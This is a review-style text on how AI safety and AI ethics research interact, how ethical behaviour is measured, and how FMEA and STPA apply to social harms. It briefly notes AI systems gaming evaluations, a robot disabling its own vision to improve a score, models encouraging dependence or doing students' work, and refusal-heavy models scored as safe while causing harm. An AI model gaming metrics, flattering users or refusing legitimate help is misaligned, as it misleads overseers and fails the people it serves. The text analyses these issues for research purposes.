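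### Papers that discuss the other field

Researchers can use each other's work without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for signs of this in 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES and in 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers include preprints and work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, whereas Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score the 3,536 papers whose full text was available. Each paper received one score from 1 to 4 for how directly it engaged with the other field's positions, and another for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They found that 95.4% of the papers scored below 3 on both scales, which they call disengagement. Only 59 papers scored at least 3 on both, which they call critical bridging.

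The two researchers checked 272 of the papers by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own judgement if persuaded, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The initial figures better indicate how well independent readers would agree.

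The count of 59 is also less certain than it looks, because the hand check covered every paper the model had not first labeled disengaged, but only 100 of the 3,373 it had. If the model had mislabeled just 2% of those 3,373, it would have missed about 67 papers that do engage with the other field, and the sample of 100 would probably have included only two of them.

"Disengagement" also suggests a deliberate choice, which the scores don't measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a refusal to engage, but a paper can also score low because it covers a narrow technical problem that gives no reason to mention the other field. Forty percent of safety papers and 25 percent of ethics papers refer to the other field at least once, mostly in passing.

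The bridging papers mostly concern values. About 31% of them deal with normative and moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None deals with robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. At the disengaged papers' rate, about 12 of the 59 would have, and the difference is statistically significant. However, one researcher assigned the topics from titles and abstracts, with at most three detailed topics per paper, and nobody independently checked them. This method would miss a bridging paper that covered robustness only in a later section.

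Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared how often papers raise a kind of harm with how often they work on a related remedy. The right-hand column below gives the range across the three groups of papers that were not disengaged, including those that mainly attack the other field.

| Topic | Disengaged papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, as a risk | 35.4% | 41.7–50.0% |
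| Fairness and inclusive design, as a remedy | 29.7% | 18.1–25.0% |
| Automation, access and environmental harms, as a risk | 26.9% | 36.1–40.6% |
| Transparency and explanation, as a remedy | 18.6% | 3.4–9.7% |

Papers that engage with the other field thus raise these harms more often but work on remedies less often. This would hinder a feedback loop, since authors who know both literatures would be especially likely to name a harm without working on a remedy. But none of the individual differences is significant after correction for multiple testing, which requires stronger evidence when researchers make many comparisons, because some differences will look large by chance. The differences are in the same direction in all three groups, so they are worth following up. They may simply arise because papers about how two fields relate are often essays, which seldom introduce new methods.

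### Mentions of harm to people

*Whose Safety?* covers far more papers but uses only their titles and abstracts. A language model classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences. After a second round of checks by a language model, 2,182 counted as safety and 4,226 as ethics. Only 11.3% of the safety papers mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in a single sentence, compared with 77.8% of the ethics papers.

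The definitions account for some of this gap. The study defines AI ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, so a high figure for ethics is almost guaranteed. It counts research on social bias in language models as ethics unless the authors treat it mainly as a frontier safety problem. A general reference to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk does not count as mentioning harm to people. An abstract about stopping a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb could therefore be counted as not mentioning such harm, even though the work is meant to prevent deaths.

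Even so, the definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. About a third of the safety papers are on interpretability, and only 2% of these mention harm to people, but leaving them out raises the safety figure to only about 16%. The figure is 26% among papers that evaluate how harmful or trustworthy a model is, where one would most expect to read about victims. A second language model agreed reasonably well about which abstracts mention such harm (kappa = 0.70). The result fairly reliably describes what safety researchers put in their abstracts, though they may discuss the people at risk later in the paper.

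The study's figures on evidence matter more for the feedback loop. Nearly 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, while only 1.1% include a study of people and 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems. Among ethics papers, 10.5% include a study of people and 4.8% use evidence from deployed systems, but both shares are low for a field concerned with effects on people. The check, one of the four tests of a closed loop, usually requires evidence from users or from a system in use. Neither field collects much of this evidence, so a joint team that only combined their usual methods would still spend most of its time scoring models.

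Sharing a conference does not seem to be enough to produce collaboration either. About two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at general machine learning and language processing conferences, as did 97% of the safety papers. Only 63 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. The two groups may have little to discuss even when they attend the same event, since nearly half of the ethics papers at two of the largest machine learning conferences concern privacy.

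### Other fields and unpublished work

*Author Multidisciplinarity and Disciplinary Roles in Field of Study Networks* (2022) notes that studies of co-authorship have often found a strong tendency for researchers to write with others in their own discipline. The question is whether safety and ethics researchers write together less often than researchers from other pairs of fields.

Feng and Kirkley (2020), in *Mixing Patterns in Interdisciplinary Collaboration Networks*, studied 2,022 researchers who work on AI in education. Most were computer scientists, so even among pairs who had never written together, 75% had the same main discipline, compared with 81% of co-author pairs. Roytburg and Miller's figure for safety and ethics, 83.1%, is much further above the level expected by chance, because those two fields are more nearly equal in size.

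Pure and applied mathematics make a closer comparison. In *Evolutionary Events in a Mathematical Sciences Research Collaboration Network*, Brunson, Fassino and colleagues (2012) linked papers that shared an author, as Roytburg and Miller did in their second network. Links between pure and applied papers were about a third as common as chance would predict. For AI safety and AI ethics, 28.8% of links connect the two fields. About half would do so by chance, so these links are nearly 60% as common as expected. By this rough measure, AI safety and AI ethics are closer than pure and applied mathematics. The comparison is not exact, because editors assigned subjects to the mathematics papers, while Roytburg and Miller relied on keywords. Still, it is a reason not to treat the gap between safety and ethics as a failure unique to AI research.

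Publication records also leave out much of the work inside companies. If an ethicist persuades a company to delay a chatbot, the only record may be an internal memo. *What holds AI safety together*, a forum post by social science doctoral students, reports draft results from 200 AI safety papers. The leading AI companies produced many of the papers but remained insular, while universities were more central to the collaboration network. This may mean that company researchers seldom work with outsiders, or only that they seldom publish with them.

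Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't capture how people are influenced by reading each other's work. If the invented lender's engineers retrained their model after reading the interviews about care gaps, a co-authorship network would still show no link between them and the interviewers.

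## Defining ethical behaviour and measuring it

A lender's engineers can't interview every applicant each time they change a model, so most of the information in a feedback loop is numerical. Halving a score called "unfairness" makes the lending fairer only if the score measures what the refused applicants were complaining about, and establishing that is harder than calculating the score.

Social scientists use the term "construct" for something they can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, and infer it from things they can observe, such as income and schooling. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this approach to algorithms. They argued that many of the harms fairness researchers discuss arise because engineers measure something that differs from the construct they care about. Fairness is also a construct, and people disagree about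 what it means, so a formula for fairness is only one attempt to measure it.

### From a concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to chatbots and similar systems in a position paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They divide measurement into four levels. For a lender that wants to treat women fairly, the levels might look like this:

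1. Background concept: everything people mean by "fair lending", which may include equal treatment, affordable credit and making up for past exclusion.
2. Systematised concept: one explicit definition. The lender decides that women and men who are equally likely to repay should have an equal chance of approval.
3. Instrument: a procedure for applying the definition. An analyst counts applicants as reliable if they have repaid loans for five years without missing a payment, then compares the approval rates of reliable women and reliable men.
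4. Score: the result, say 72% for the women and 80% for the men.

Researchers then question the score and may return to any of the earlier levels. Women who have never borrowed have no repayment record, for instance, so the analyst's procedure leaves them out. The analyst could fix this by looking at rent payments instead, which changes only the instrument. But if the women object that a loan at 30% interest is no use to them, a better procedure won't help, because the definition doesn't include price.

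Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. A team says it wants fairness and then, without defining it, computes whichever fairness measure is available. When somebody objects to the score, it is hard to tell whether they reject the definition or the procedure. Writing the definition down also lets more people join the argument, since a lawyer or a borrower can dispute a sentence about repayment without reading code. Ethicists and people who have suffered a harm can therefore contribute most easily at the second level.

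Many language model benchmarks don't define what they claim to measure. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025), a different work from Rismani and colleagues' similarly titled review, examined 445 benchmarks. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), 21.7% of them had no such definition, only 16.0% came with any statistical test of the benchmark's own properties, and nearly all had at least one weakness in construct validity. The recommendations in *Measuring what Matters* begin with defining the phenomenon and measuring only that phenomenon.

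### A worked example: the four-fifths rule

Suppose that in one quarter a lender approves 30% of the women who apply and 45% of the men. The disparate impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67, below the 0.80 threshold set by the four-fifths rule, so the lender fails. In the next quarter it approves 40% of the women and 45% of the men. The ratio is now 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89, and the lender passes.

Neither figure shows whether the lender harmed any borrowers. In the first quarter, it may have refused women who could not have afforded the repayments and were better off without the loan. In the second, it may have approved more women by selling them loans they could not afford. The change means 100 more loans for every 1,000 women who applied. The ratio is 0.89 whether all 100 of those borrowers prosper or all 100 default and lose their savings.

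The ratio can also conceal a large difference. If a lender approves 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, which passes easily. Yet the lender refuses 2% of the men and 10% of the women, so a woman is five times as likely to be refused. With few applicants, chance can decide whether a lender passes. A small branch that has 20 applicants of each sex and approves nine men fails with a ratio of 0.67 if it approves six women, but passes with 0.89 if it approves eight.

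American federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 to help spot discrimination in hiring. The threshold does not come from a study of what happens to people who are refused loans. For a lender, the ratio shows only how much approval rates differed between groups of applicants over a given period. A low ratio is a good reason for the lender to investigate.

### Kinds of validity

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability from validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when someone repeats it under the same conditions. The approval ratio is perfectly reliable, because anyone who divides the same two rates gets the same answer. Validity is harder to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into several kinds.

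| Kind of validity | What to ask | How the approval ratio does as a measure of fair lending |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look sensible to people who know the subject? | Fairly well, since a large gap in approvals looks suspicious |
| Content | Does it cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Badly, since it ignores interest rates and women who never apply |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same concept? | Not always, since equally reliable women and men may have equal chances while the overall rates differ |
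| Discriminant | Does it stay the same when only something unrelated changes? | Badly, since an advertisement that attracts less reliable men lowers the men's approval rate and raises the ratio |
| Predictive | Does it predict outcomes that the concept ought to affect? | Unknown until someone follows the refused applicants |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what researchers have good reason to expect? | It should fall if the lender starts penalising gaps in employment that are more common among women |
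| Consequential | What happens when people start using it? | Branch staff may talk women out of applying, so that refusals never reach the records |

A measure can do well on some of these and badly on others, so its validity depends on how it is used. The approval ratio may be good enough for deciding which branches to inspect but useless as proof that a repair helped anyone.

Face validity is the easiest to establish but provides the least evidence that a measure works. For a feedback loop, predictive and consequential validity matter most. A better score gives no reason to expect less harm unless the measure has predictive validity, and a measure without consequential validity may stop working once managers set a target for it. Much like the branch staff, the cleaning robot that disables its own vision improves the number without fixing the problem.

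In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, recommends two questions that biology students ask when they meet to critique published papers: what did the researchers actually measure, and which claims does that support? For example, a paper may claim that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it, but cells can also contain less because they destroy the protein faster. A drop in a chatbot's toxicity score is similarly ambiguous, since the chatbot may have become less toxic or may just have stopped discussing the subjects that the test covers.

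### What 791 measures cover

Rismani and colleagues conducted the largest survey of how researchers quantify ethical principles, drawing 791 measures from 257 papers. They sorted the measures by ethical principle, by the part of the system each one assesses, and by type of harm, using Shelby and colleagues' five types. Four principles account for about 90% of the measures.

| Principle | Share of measures | What the measures mostly assess | Harms they mostly concern |
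|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 46.4% | The model or its output (87.5%) | Representational, allocative or quality-of-service (95.6%) |
| Transparency | 21.1% | The model or its output (67.7%) | Social system (83.2%) |
| Privacy | 14.2% | Data and other input (63.4%) | Interpersonal (95.5%) |
| Trust | 10.6% | People's interaction with the output (96.4%) | Interpersonal or social system (96.4%) |
| Seven others, including dignity and sustainability | About 10% | People's interaction with the output (62.0%) | Interpersonal (53.2%) or social system (46.8%) |

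Some harms have no measure. Rismani and colleagues found none for violence that technology makes easier, such as using an app to stalk a former partner. The measures they found for harm to society at large covered only the environment and people's ability to understand a system, although Shelby and colleagues also list harms to politics, culture and the economy. A team that chose its measures from this literature would find many for a biased lending model but none for automated accounts that sway an election.

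Only 213 of the measures, or 26.9%, came with an explicit criterion for judging the result. Most of these criteria concern fairness and require some kind of equality between groups, which systems rarely achieve exactly. Others are too vague to apply. For example, the criterion that a good explanation should be sparse does not specify how many reasons a lender should give an applicant it refuses. An engineer can use a measure that lacks a criterion to rank two models, but not to decide that neither is fit to release.

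Researchers had not traced any component-level score to a harm users experienced, which matters more for a closed loop than these gaps do. HONEST, for example, is the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. A high score is a reason to worry about people who read the output, but researchers compute it without asking those people anything. To trace the score to a harm, they would have to show that people who use a high-scoring model suffer more than people who use a low-scoring one, and that other differences between the two groups don't explain this. Rismani and colleagues want researchers to distinguish measures of hazards from measures of harm. They blame the way people interpret measures like HONEST, and don't think the missing evidence makes such measures useless.

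About a sixth of the measures (17.3%) rely on people's reports of their own experience. These get closer to the people affected, but it is often unclear which hazard they indicate. For example, an applicant may trust a lending model that treats her unfairly, or distrust one that treats her fairly. Rismani and colleagues also found almost no measures that account for the passage of time, apart from those in a few papers on energy use and emissions, although many harms develop slowly.

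The review's main search covered papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, and the researchers stopped collecting studies in February 2024. It therefore misses most of the work on today's chatbots and deals mainly with systems built for a single purpose, such as lending. It also covers only peer-reviewed computing papers that propose a measure, so it would leave out a sociologist's later study testing one of those measures against people's lives. The exact shares in each category depend a good deal on judgement, since two researchers independently coded the first 100 measures but the lead author coded most of the rest. The finding that no paper traced a score through to the people harmed is probably more reliable, because such a paper would have stood out.

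### Compliance with published rules

It is harder to measure whether a chatbot behaves ethically than whether a lending model does, because people may ask the same chatbot about a rash, a divorce and a school essay. Researchers usually measure ethical alignment, the agreement between a system's behaviour and a stated set of moral requirements, so the result depends heavily on who states those requirements.

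The developer often defines what counts as ethical behaviour for a model. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution. Anyone can then test whether a model behaves as its developer says it should. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers in *SpecEval* (2025). They extracted more than 100 statements from such documents, generated prompts to test each one and had language models judge the answers. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20%, even though the judges included the developers' own models.

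A high score on such a test shows that, in the judge's opinion, a model mostly kept its maker's promises on the test's prompts. It can't show that the promises were good. For example, if a bank's rules require its chatbot to recommend the bank's own loans, a chatbot that always obeys scores 100%, even when it steers a customer away from a cheaper loan elsewhere. Rules can also conflict. If one rule requires a model to respect users' choices and another requires it to protect them from harm, the judge has to decide which rule takes priority when a user asks for help with a dangerous diet, so the score depends partly on the judge's own moral view.

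Published rules suit a feedback loop fairly well. An ethicist can point to the sentence that allowed a harm and propose a replacement, and engineers can retest the model against the new wording. An outsider can also check whether the company changed the sentence, which is seldom possible with a decision known only to the company's engineers.

### Safety evaluations

Developers also test for harm directly. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) advises on designing, running and reporting such tests, and acknowledges how much depends on them. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the new model scored better on evaluations that somebody built. It uses the results to decide whether a model is ready to release, which safeguards to add and what the next round of safety training should address. In terms of the four tests, the company uses its scores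 in engineering decisions and carries them into its next mitigation. Whether that mitigation addresses the right harms depends on who decided what the evaluations should count as harm.

Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. The evaluator has to judge whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. Some test users ask for something harmful, such as instructions for hurting themselves. Others mean no harm but ask about something risky, such as the right dose of a drug.

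The drug example shows why evaluators have to define ethical behaviour before they score it. A model that refuses every question about doses will never give a wrong dose, so an evaluation that counted refusals as safe would give it a perfect score. But a parent with a feverish child at night may then guess the dose. Anthropic's definition allows an evaluator to count that refusal as a failure, because it made harm more likely. To do so, the evaluator needs to know what parents do after a refusal, which isn't recorded in transcripts of a model's answers.

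A newer model's better score supports a claim about how it and an older model responded to the same inputs. Even that comparison can mislead if developers have trained the newer model on similar questions. Anthropic warns that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game.

### Tests of moral competence

A model can give the right answer to a moral question for poor reasons, or because it has seen the question before. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

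Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether to tell a patient about a minor medication error, and the chatbot recommends honesty. It may have weighed the patient's interest in knowing, or it may have reproduced the usual advice. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these apart the facsimile problem. Researchers can investigate it by varying the case. The answer shouldn't change if the nurse has a different name, but it might well change if the patient has asked not to hear about minor errors. In one of their examples, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A model might reasonably raise concerns about the family's relationships, but if it objects that this is incest, it is responding to a superficial resemblance.

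Moral situations involve many considerations, and reasonable people and cultures disagree about how to weigh them. A test that accepts only one answer to every dilemma will therefore partly measure agreement with whoever wrote it. A fairer test could accept a range of answers and penalise only those outside it, although someone would still have to set the range.

Moral philosophers and psychologists would do most of the defining here. A good result would help predict how a model will behave in cases nobody tested, because a model that responds to the right considerations is more likely to cope with them. But harm depends on the people and organisation around the model as well as on the model's competence. If a chatbot advises a nurse well but the hospital punishes anyone who reports an error, patients may be no better off.

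### Rules from the public

Developers can instead ask the public what the rules should be. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. Public input gives the rules a kind of legitimacy that a company's own document lacks. If a model complies, its developer can say that the model follows rules a particular group of people endorsed.

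But a public vote can miss harms that affect few people. If 2% of the public depend on a screen reader, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 such people. They could all vote for a rule about describing images and have almost no effect on the result. The other 980 may overlook the rule without opposing it, since most of them will never have needed it. Public votes are therefore better at settling disputes about values than at discovering who is getting hurt, so a developer would also need something like the interviews with refused borrowers.

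### Expert-written metrics: ImpactBench

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, most of them at the MIT Media Lab, wanted to let people who study harm define what a benchmark measures without having to build it. After a two-day workshop, they invited experts and organisations to propose behaviours worth testing. Contributors had to define the concept, cite evidence that it mattered and supply criteria for recognising the behaviour. The team also adapted existing benchmarks, including KORA, which covers risks to children.

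The result, ImpactBench, has 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Of these, 460 concern desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 concern undesirable behaviour, such as encouraging excessive use. Calling the metrics "expert-written" slightly overstates the experts' role, because a language model drafted them from the source material and the project's own experts then revised, merged or removed them. Part of the step from a systematised concept to an instrument was therefore automated.

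Another language model wrote three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version of the user. A simulated user then held a six-turn conversation with the model under test and tried to make it fail. In one scenario, a learner who is choosing between a design course and a programming course asks the model to decide. The learner keeps pressing for an answer and may mention an approaching deadline in the third turn. A separate model judged whether each conversation showed the behaviour being measured, which in this example is encouraging the learner to weigh up the options despite the pressure. With 809 metrics, three scenarios per metric, two ages and ten models, there were 48,540 conversations.

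The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found the weakest results in learning and skill development, where models avoided undesirable behaviour only 16.3% of the time. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes a conversation in which a model began by asking a stressed student for ideas and a few turns later handed over a finished essay.

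The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the 53.1% doesn't show that chatbots harm people in nearly half of their conversations. The metrics describe what models do, and Tech and Social Cohesion notes that the grades don't measure long-term effects on people's lives. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite research suggesting that students who receive finished essays may learn less, but the benchmark did not test any students.

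The automated judge's verdict matched that of the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667. This agreement is respectable for such subtle judgements, but the judge still differed from the majority in one case in six.

Errors on that scale could change the main result if they ran in one direction. Suppose the judge erred in one-sixth of the harm evaluations, always by reporting bad behaviour where experts would find none. The models' true rate of avoiding harm would then be about 70%, slightly above the 68.7% for desirable behaviour, and the gap would vanish. If the judge instead always missed bad behaviour that experts would find, the true rate would be about 36%. Neither extreme is likely, but a reader needs to know which kind of error is more common before drawing strong conclusions from a 15-point difference.

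Even perfect agreement would show only that the judge applies the definitions as experts do, and some of the definitions are debatable. ImpactBench counts it as harmful to complete a student's task without teaching anything. That seems right for a 14-year-old's homework, but less obviously right for an adult learner who has finished the coursework and urgently needs a covering letter. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also ask where appropriate affirmation ends and harmful flattery begins, and they allow outsiders to propose new metrics and retire old ones as evidence accumulates.

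The benchmark is probably most useful for deciding what to study next. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that, on one measure of emotional dependence, models talking to a simulated teenager were 20 percentage points more likely to use cues such as promising always to be there. Engineers could act on that now, and psychologists could find out whether such promises affect real teenagers. The psychologists' work would require real people, and researchers have started to look for answers in real conversations.

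### Where experts disagree: Elevate

Experts may agree that a harm is serious and still disagree about where it begins. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the murder of 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019, encountered this disagreement when it built Elevate, a benchmark for whether chatbots push people towards violence. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the foundation, about its tests of 11 chatbots.

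Earlier tests mostly measured whether a model would help somebody plan an attack or make a weapon. Rice's team wanted to know what happens before that point, while a person's motive is still forming. In some of their scenarios, a user looks for information about extremist ideas, and the model should recognise when to withhold a complete answer. In others, the user has a grievance, and the model should avoid making it more extreme. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still do badly on the second kind by agreeing warmly with everything an angry person says.

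The foundation chose its criteria through workshops with governments, civil society groups, researchers and technology companies, and kept the three areas they agreed on most. The most basic is that a model should avoid ideological escalation. Choosing by consensus makes the criteria easier to defend, but a harm that matters greatly to one group and little to the others is likely to be left out. The foundation's community includes people who work on violent extremism professionally. It is harder to tell whether it includes people wrongly treated as suspects by ordinary counter-extremism measures, who might set different limits.

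The judges disagreed too. A chatbot fails a scenario if most of them say it did, and Rice told Jankowicz that the team chose not to require unanimity because people dispute what counts as harm at this early stage. With five judges, a three-to-two vote to fail would produce the same verdict as a unanimous one. An engineer who sees only the total score can't tell whether the chatbot needs repair or the definition of harm may need improving. Publishing how the judges split on each conversation would show which failures were disputed.

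A failure on Elevate therefore means that most judges thought a chatbot handled a test conversation badly. It doesn't show that anyone would have become violent. Violence is so rare that such a prediction would be hard to check, and a benchmark of this kind may have to rest on what researchers already know about radicalisation.

Some of the causes also lie outside any chatbot's replies. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, wrote about the need for such a benchmark after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The shooter had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. According to Windeler and Rice, OpenAI's safety team recommended action but the company did not contact the local police. Better replies might have helped earlier on, but testing replies can't show whether a company will act when its own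 staff recommend it.

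## Hazard analysis applied to social harms

System safety engineers have methods for analysing a chatbot together with the staff who read its alerts and the managers who decide when to release it, ideally before anyone gets hurt. A benchmark can score the chatbot's replies, but it leaves out these people. Researchers have tried two of the engineers' methods on AI. They use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for ways each part or step can fail, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for ways that control of the whole system can go wrong.

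### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, including on the space shuttle and American nuclear power plants. Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner, and many of its users are teenagers. A filter is supposed to recognise messages about suicide and display a helpline number. Following the steps that Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) describe in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, an FMEA of the filter might go like this:

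1. Name the function: recognise users who are in danger.
2. Identify a failure mode, which is a way the function can go wrong: the filter misses teenage slang.
3. Describe the effect and score its severity from 1 to 10. A suicidal user gets no help, so the score is 10.
4. Find the cause and score its likelihood. The filter learned from adults' messages, and the analysts choose 5.
5. List the controls that might reveal the failure, and score how hard it is to detect. Staff review only the conversations that the filter flags, so they never see the ones it misses. The score is 9.
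6. Multiply the scores to get a risk priority number, here 10 × 5 × 9 = 450 out of a possible 1,000.
7. Recommend repairs, starting with the failure modes that have the highest numbers.

A filter that reacts to song lyrics might get 3 × 8 × 2 = 48, because the failure is mild but common, and users complain about it. The team would therefore work on slang first.

The ranking looks more exact than it is. A rare, fairly easy-to-detect failure that could kill someone scores 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, the same as a nuisance rated 3 × 5 × 4. The likelihood score is especially doubtful for social harms. One research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that people may not know whether such a risk is 10% or 90% likely. If analysts can't choose between a 1 and a 9, the final number can vary ninefold.

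Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can also overlook harm that occurs when every part works. For example, the filter may recognise a teenager's message and the chatbot may display the right phone number, but the teenager shares a bedroom and can't phone anyone without being overheard.

### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA starts with losses, which can involve anything stakeholders find unacceptable to lose. Analysts identify the hazards that could lead to each loss, then invert each hazard to get a constraint that the system must satisfy. Next they draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Every controller, whether a person or a program, has a process model, which is its representation of the current situation.

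An unsafe control action is an instruction that leads to a hazard, or the failure to give an instruction that is needed. Thomas (2024) explains in *STPA Introduction* that the Mars lander's unsafe control action was disabling the thrusters in flight, which happened because the process model wrongly showed the spacecraft as already on the ground. Analysts write loss scenarios to explain how such errors could happen, then turn the scenarios into design requirements.

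### A worked example: the companion chatbot

The company begins with the loss "a user in crisis is not helped". A researcher who has interviewed teenagers adds the loss "someone uses a teenager's private disclosure against them". The company might not have thought of this, but some teenagers have good reason to hide a crisis from a parent.

For the first loss, the hazard is that the service continues an ordinary conversation with a user who has signalled danger. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the service must not do so. The constraint is still too vague to test because it doesn't specify what counts as a signal or when ordinary conversation may resume.

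Engineers supply most of the control structure diagram because they know what each component sends to the others. Managers set targets and release dates, and a safety team sets the crisis policy. A monitoring program reads each conversation and can switch the chatbot into crisis mode, in which it drops any role-play, asks whether the user is safe and offers contact with a counsellor. The user's messages go back to the monitor. The safety team receives a count of how often crisis mode is triggered, and managers receive figures on complaints and minutes of use. Nobody at the company learns whether users got help, a problem already visible in the diagram.

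The analysts then ask how the instruction to enter crisis mode could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to check.

| Problem with the instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | A user says goodbye in indirect language and the monitor does nothing |
| It does harm | The monitor interrupts a user who is describing a friend's funeral, and the user stops talking about it |
| It comes at the wrong time | The monitor reacts 20 messages after the first sign of danger |
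| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The monitor ends crisis mode when the user types "jk, I'm fine" |

It took both an engineer and a youth counsellor to find the scenario in which a teenager discloses danger and then says it was a joke. The engineer knew that the monitor scores each message separately, so one harmless message changes its process model from "in danger" to "safe", but had no reason to think this was wrong. The counsellor knew that a denial is weak evidence of safety, because teenagers may take back a disclosure when they are embarrassed or afraid that their parents will find out, but did not know that the software relied on denials.

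Under the resulting design constraint, a user's denial alone must never end crisis mode within 24 hours of the user signalling danger. Counsellors write 200 test conversations in which a user signals danger and then takes it back, and engineers run them before every release. If crisis mode ends early in any of them, the chatbot fails. Another 200 conversations about sad but safe subjects check that the monitor does not interrupt too often. Someone has to set a criterion for how many interruptions are acceptable, and Rismani and colleagues found that most published measures lack such a criterion. The counsellor and the ethicist can help set it, because it depends on how much a needless interruption hurts.

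Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to look for cases in which a controller gives the right instruction but it doesn't work. The teenager in the shared bedroom is one such case, and the resulting constraint is that crisis mode must offer at least one way to reach a counsellor without speaking.

### Practitioners' first impressions

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, by Rismani and colleagues, reports interviews with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewers spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed each one for ten minutes.

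Most participants wanted more structure than they had, and thought both methods would provide it. They liked that STPA starts with stakeholders and what they could lose, and several noticed that FMEA barely covers how people use a system. Both methods were hard to apply to the inside of a large model, whose functions don't correspond to separate parts. An ethicist warned that STPA would replace social phenomena with inadequate proxies.

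Participants expected more trouble from their employers than from the methods. Companies reward product teams for launching products, so a long analysis looks like a delay. One product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". The people who understand a harm are also seldom on the product team, and finding them and explaining the product to them takes time.

These reactions came from people with no training in safety engineering, after a short introduction. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers, so the study offers little evidence about whether the people who would build the safeguards would accept the results. Participants also ran out of time to discuss loss scenarios properly, the step at which the chatbot's engineer and counsellor needed each other most.

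### Trials on image generators and medical systems

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) carried out the analyses in *Beyond the ML Model*. They held workshops with 15 artists who used text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions, and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models. The lead author then applied both methods to three stages of development and use, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

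| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | One of the problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 | A filter for non-English text also removes new English words (both methods) |
| Combining the model with safety filters | 14 | 16 | The product team never sees the results of the filter that checks images (STPA) |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 | An artist can't produce images of concepts from their own culture (FMEA) |

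The word filter is a technical choice that can cause social harm. New words often come from marginalised groups, so a model trained without them may work badly for artists from those groups. Rismani and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this problem. STPA also revealed problems between teams, such as ethics staff sending their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

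Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they describe, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They wrote the STPA handbook, so independent evidence would be welcome. This trial can't provide it because one person led both analyses of each stage and could carry ideas from one to the other.

The analysis also missed two things that many artists care about, their income and companies' use of their pictures as training data. Rismani and colleagues mention both concerns in their introduction to the subject, but none of the six losses in the analysis (creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation) covers either. They had invited only artists who already worked with the models, and had left the collection of the source data out of the analysis. Artists who refuse to use the tools might have named other losses.

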